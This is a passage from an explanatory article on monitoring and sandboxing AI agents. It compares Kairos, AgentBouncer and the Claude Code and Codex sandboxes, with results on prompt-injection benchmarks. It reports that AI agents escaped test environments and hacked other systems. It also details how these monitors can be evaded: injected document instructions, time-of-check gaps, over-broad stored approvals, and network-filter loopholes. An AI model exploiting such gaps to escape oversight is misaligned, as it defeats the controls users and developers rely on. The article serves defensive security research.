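This requires control over everything that leaves the agent's environment. Kairos runs the unmodified agent program, along with its tools and any processes they start, in a small virtual machine (a microVM). The only exits are the project folder, the network and the terminal through which the user gives the task. A monitor outside the virtual machine handles all three, so tool calls and scripts the agent has written reach it in the same form, as file operations and network requests.

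The user or administrator writes a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the data that each destination may receive. For each effect *e*, the monitor applies these rules:

> Refuse *e* if an explicit rule forbids it. Release *e* if every value that steers it comes from a trusted source, and its data is no more sensitive than its target may receive. Otherwise, defer the decision on *e*.

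The steering values include the recipient of a message and the command to run. For example, an email may quote an untrusted web page, but its recipient's address must come from a trusted source. The monitor can't follow an address through the model's reasoning, so it checks that the text of the address matches one the agent received from a trusted source, ignoring capitalization and spaces.

An "oracle" decides whether to allow each deferred effect. The oracle is normally a second language model, but it can be a person. It receives the user's task, the record of what the agent has done and the origin of each value. It can't overrule a refusal by the policy, and if its answer is unreadable, Kairos refuses the effect.

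How long Kairos can wait depends on the effect:

| Effect | What Kairos can do |
|---|---|
| Changing or deleting a project file | Stage the change in a separate layer, then apply or discard it |
| Sending a web request when the agent needs only a confirmation | Hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply |
| Sending a web request when the agent needs the actual answer | Decide before sending it |
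| Replying to the user | Let it through, because Kairos doesn't judge the text of replies |

The prototype assumes that requests to fetch something need a real answer and that requests to change something can wait. This rule is rough because a request to place an order may return an order number that the agent needs for its next step.

After a deferral, Kairos also holds the effects that follow, because they may depend on an effect that never really happened. The prototype can hold only one such group at a time. If another effect needs holding, the oracle must decide on the first group, perhaps before the evidence has appeared. Kairos can discard the staged files, but it can't remove the episode from the agent's context, so it tells the agent what it refused.

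### What Kairos's results measure

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three benchmarks in which malicious instructions appear in material that the agent reads:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | With Kairos | Harmless tasks completed without a defence | With Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, with open-ended tasks | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
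| AutoDojo, with an attacker that adapts | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

On AgentDojo, a defence called CaMeL allowed even fewer attacks (0.2%) but completed only 38.0% of the harmless tasks. CaMeL has the model write a program from the user's task, then runs that program under rules about where data may go.

In the harmless AgentDojo runs, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the oracle, and the oracle refused only one of the rest. When the researchers refused every deferred effect instead, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 42.7%, and security did not measurably improve. As with AgentBouncer, the fixed rules provided most of the security, and the model made the system usable.

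Holding effects was more of a problem on the open-ended tasks. During attacks, Kairos reduced the share of these tasks that the agent completed from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often depended on held effects. In harmless runs on AgentDojo, the oracle increased the number of tokens (units of text) that the models processed by 17.7%. The isolation layer added about two milliseconds per file operation, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

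However, none of these success rates comes from an agent running in the microVM. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers used an adapter that gave Kairos the name and arguments of each tool call. The policy also listed which tools had reversible effects. In use, the monitor would receive only file operations and network requests. The tests are good evidence for the method of judging effects when information about the tools is available, but weaker evidence for how well the method works at the boundary Kairos was designed for. The agents ran on old models such as GPT-4.1, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

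### Purpose at one layer, effects at the other

The adapter gave Kairos information that a monitor at the operating-system boundary normally lacks. A few examples show what each layer has to work with:

| Action | What a check on the tool call receives | What a check at the system boundary receives |
|---|---|---|
| A project's tests secretly read a private key | A command to run the tests | A request to open the key file |
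| An agent refunds a customer | The refund tool, the customer and the amount | A web request to a payment service |
| An agent clears out an old folder | A command to delete the folder, and perhaps a reason | A long series of deletions |

Checking at the system boundary is clearly better in the first case, because the tool call doesn't mention the key. In the second, a rule such as "refund no more than $50" is easy to write for the refund tool, but to enforce it, a monitor of web requests would have to decrypt the request and know how that payment service formats an amount. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that a policy at their boundary can express only some of the rules that a policy about tools can.

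The tool layer is also a better place to record whether an action can be undone. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) recommends classifying tool calls as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and requiring extra authorization for irreversible ones. A compensable action can't be undone but can be offset, as a refund offsets a payment. The platform has to classify the calls because tools don't declare all their side effects, and its classification can still be wrong if a tool does something hidden.

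Ordinary sandboxes also control access to resources rather than actions, and their error messages confuse agents, according to *ActPlane* (2026), which presents another system for enforcing rules on agents through the operating system. AgentBouncer and Kairos both try to take an action's purpose into account by giving a model the user's task and some of the agent's history. But an attacker may be able to influence that material. In AgentBouncer's tests, attacks that inserted text into the user's task succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for other attacks. The adaptive attacks that still succeeded against Kairos exploited tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document, because the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

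Hempel and colleagues describe the two kinds of check as complementary, as does *ContractWarden* (2026), which proposes enforcing limits on agents inside the kernel. That seems right, because each rule can be enforced where the necessary information is available. A company could put its refund limit in the tool layer and block access to private keys at the system boundary.

### Gaps after the check

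Checking system calls can still leave a gap between check and use. AgentBouncer appears to use seccomp's notification feature, which the Linux man-pages warn against using for security decisions. A malicious tool could change its request while waiting for AgentBouncer's answer. Joos and Pradel don't discuss this problem. AgentBouncer could avoid much of it by opening files itself, as Ostia's helper did, but they don't say that it does. They also don't mention io_uring, whose queued operations a seccomp filter can't check.

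*ContractWarden* instead builds on LSM's hooks, which run after the kernel has found the object. Linux also lets such a system attach its information to the kernel's own record of a file or process, rather than to an identifying number that the kernel may later reuse.

Kairos closes the gap differently. Its monitor applies the staged change or sends the held request itself, so the agent can't substitute another one outside the virtual machine. But the delay can create a new gap, because the reason for an effect may no longer hold even though the effect is still the one the oracle approved. For example, the user may edit a file while Kairos holds a change to it, or a customer may cancel the order that a waiting request refers to.

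Stored approvals raise the same issue. AgentBouncer discards its stored decisions at the end of each task but treats them as valid until then. If someone changes a script after the arbiter allows it to run, the changed version can run without another decision. The damage is limited because the script's new file and network requests still need approval. Extending a decision to a whole folder is riskier. In one test, the arbiter allowed a harmless command to read information about the processor and extended the approval to all of /sys, a large tree of system information. A malicious tool later used that approval to read a kernel setting. Mistakes of this kind accounted for 2 of the 36 successful attacks.

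Each approval from Kairos's oracle covers a single effect, so another effect with the same untrusted value needs a new decision. This avoids stale approvals from the oracle but adds to the delays in long tasks. By contrast, once the agent has received an address from a source the policy trusts, the monitor keeps that address on its list of trusted values, even if the source later removes it.

Neither system can control what a remote server does with a request after receiving it. AgentBouncer has to decide before forwarding a request, while Kairos can wait in some cases, but neither can recall a request or undo its effect once it has left. Kairos also lets through all traffic to the model's provider, because the agent can't work without its model. It therefore can't monitor any tools, such as web search, that the provider runs on its own servers.

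### Sandboxes shipped with coding agents

Kairos's guarantees assume that nothing escapes from the virtual machine. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. These disclosures are evidence that developers need to check the isolation as well as the agent inside it.

The sandboxes in current coding agents are simpler than AgentBouncer or Kairos. The operating system enforces fixed limits on files and network connections, without a model judging each request. On macOS, both Claude Code and Codex use Apple's Seatbelt system, and on Linux both use a program called bubblewrap. Their defaults differ considerably, according to Anthropic and OpenAI:

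| | Claude Code | Codex, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Project folder and a temporary folder | Project folder and temporary folders |
| Network access for commands | Normally asks about each new host | Off |
| Sandbox on Windows without the Linux subsystem | None | Codex's own Windows sandbox |

Even inside these writable folders, both products protect certain files. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, stops commands from changing the settings that determine what the agent may do. Otherwise, one command could relax the limits on the next command.

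Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost any file on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access. If the sandbox can't start because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, though administrators can make it exit instead. OpenAI is more cautious when the sandboxing program bubblewrap is missing, since Codex tries a bundled replacement and warns the user.

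Claude Code can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. It can ask the user first, but if an existing rule allows the command, it retries without asking. The user may have written that rule to avoid prompts for a harmless command, without meaning to give the command access to the whole computer. Turning off these retries prevents this, though commands that the user has specifically excluded from the sandbox still run outside it.

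Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can leak data it can read, even if the whole agent program runs in a container or virtual machine. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, already runs in a full virtual machine.

Restricting the network to approved hosts reduces this risk but leaves gaps. Claude Code's proxy normally checks the host name that a program supplies and does not inspect the encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach an unapproved host. Codex's optional network filter looks up a host's IP address and blocks private addresses, but the name may resolve to a different address when the connection is made. OpenAI says that fully preventing this would require tying the connection to the address that Codex checked.
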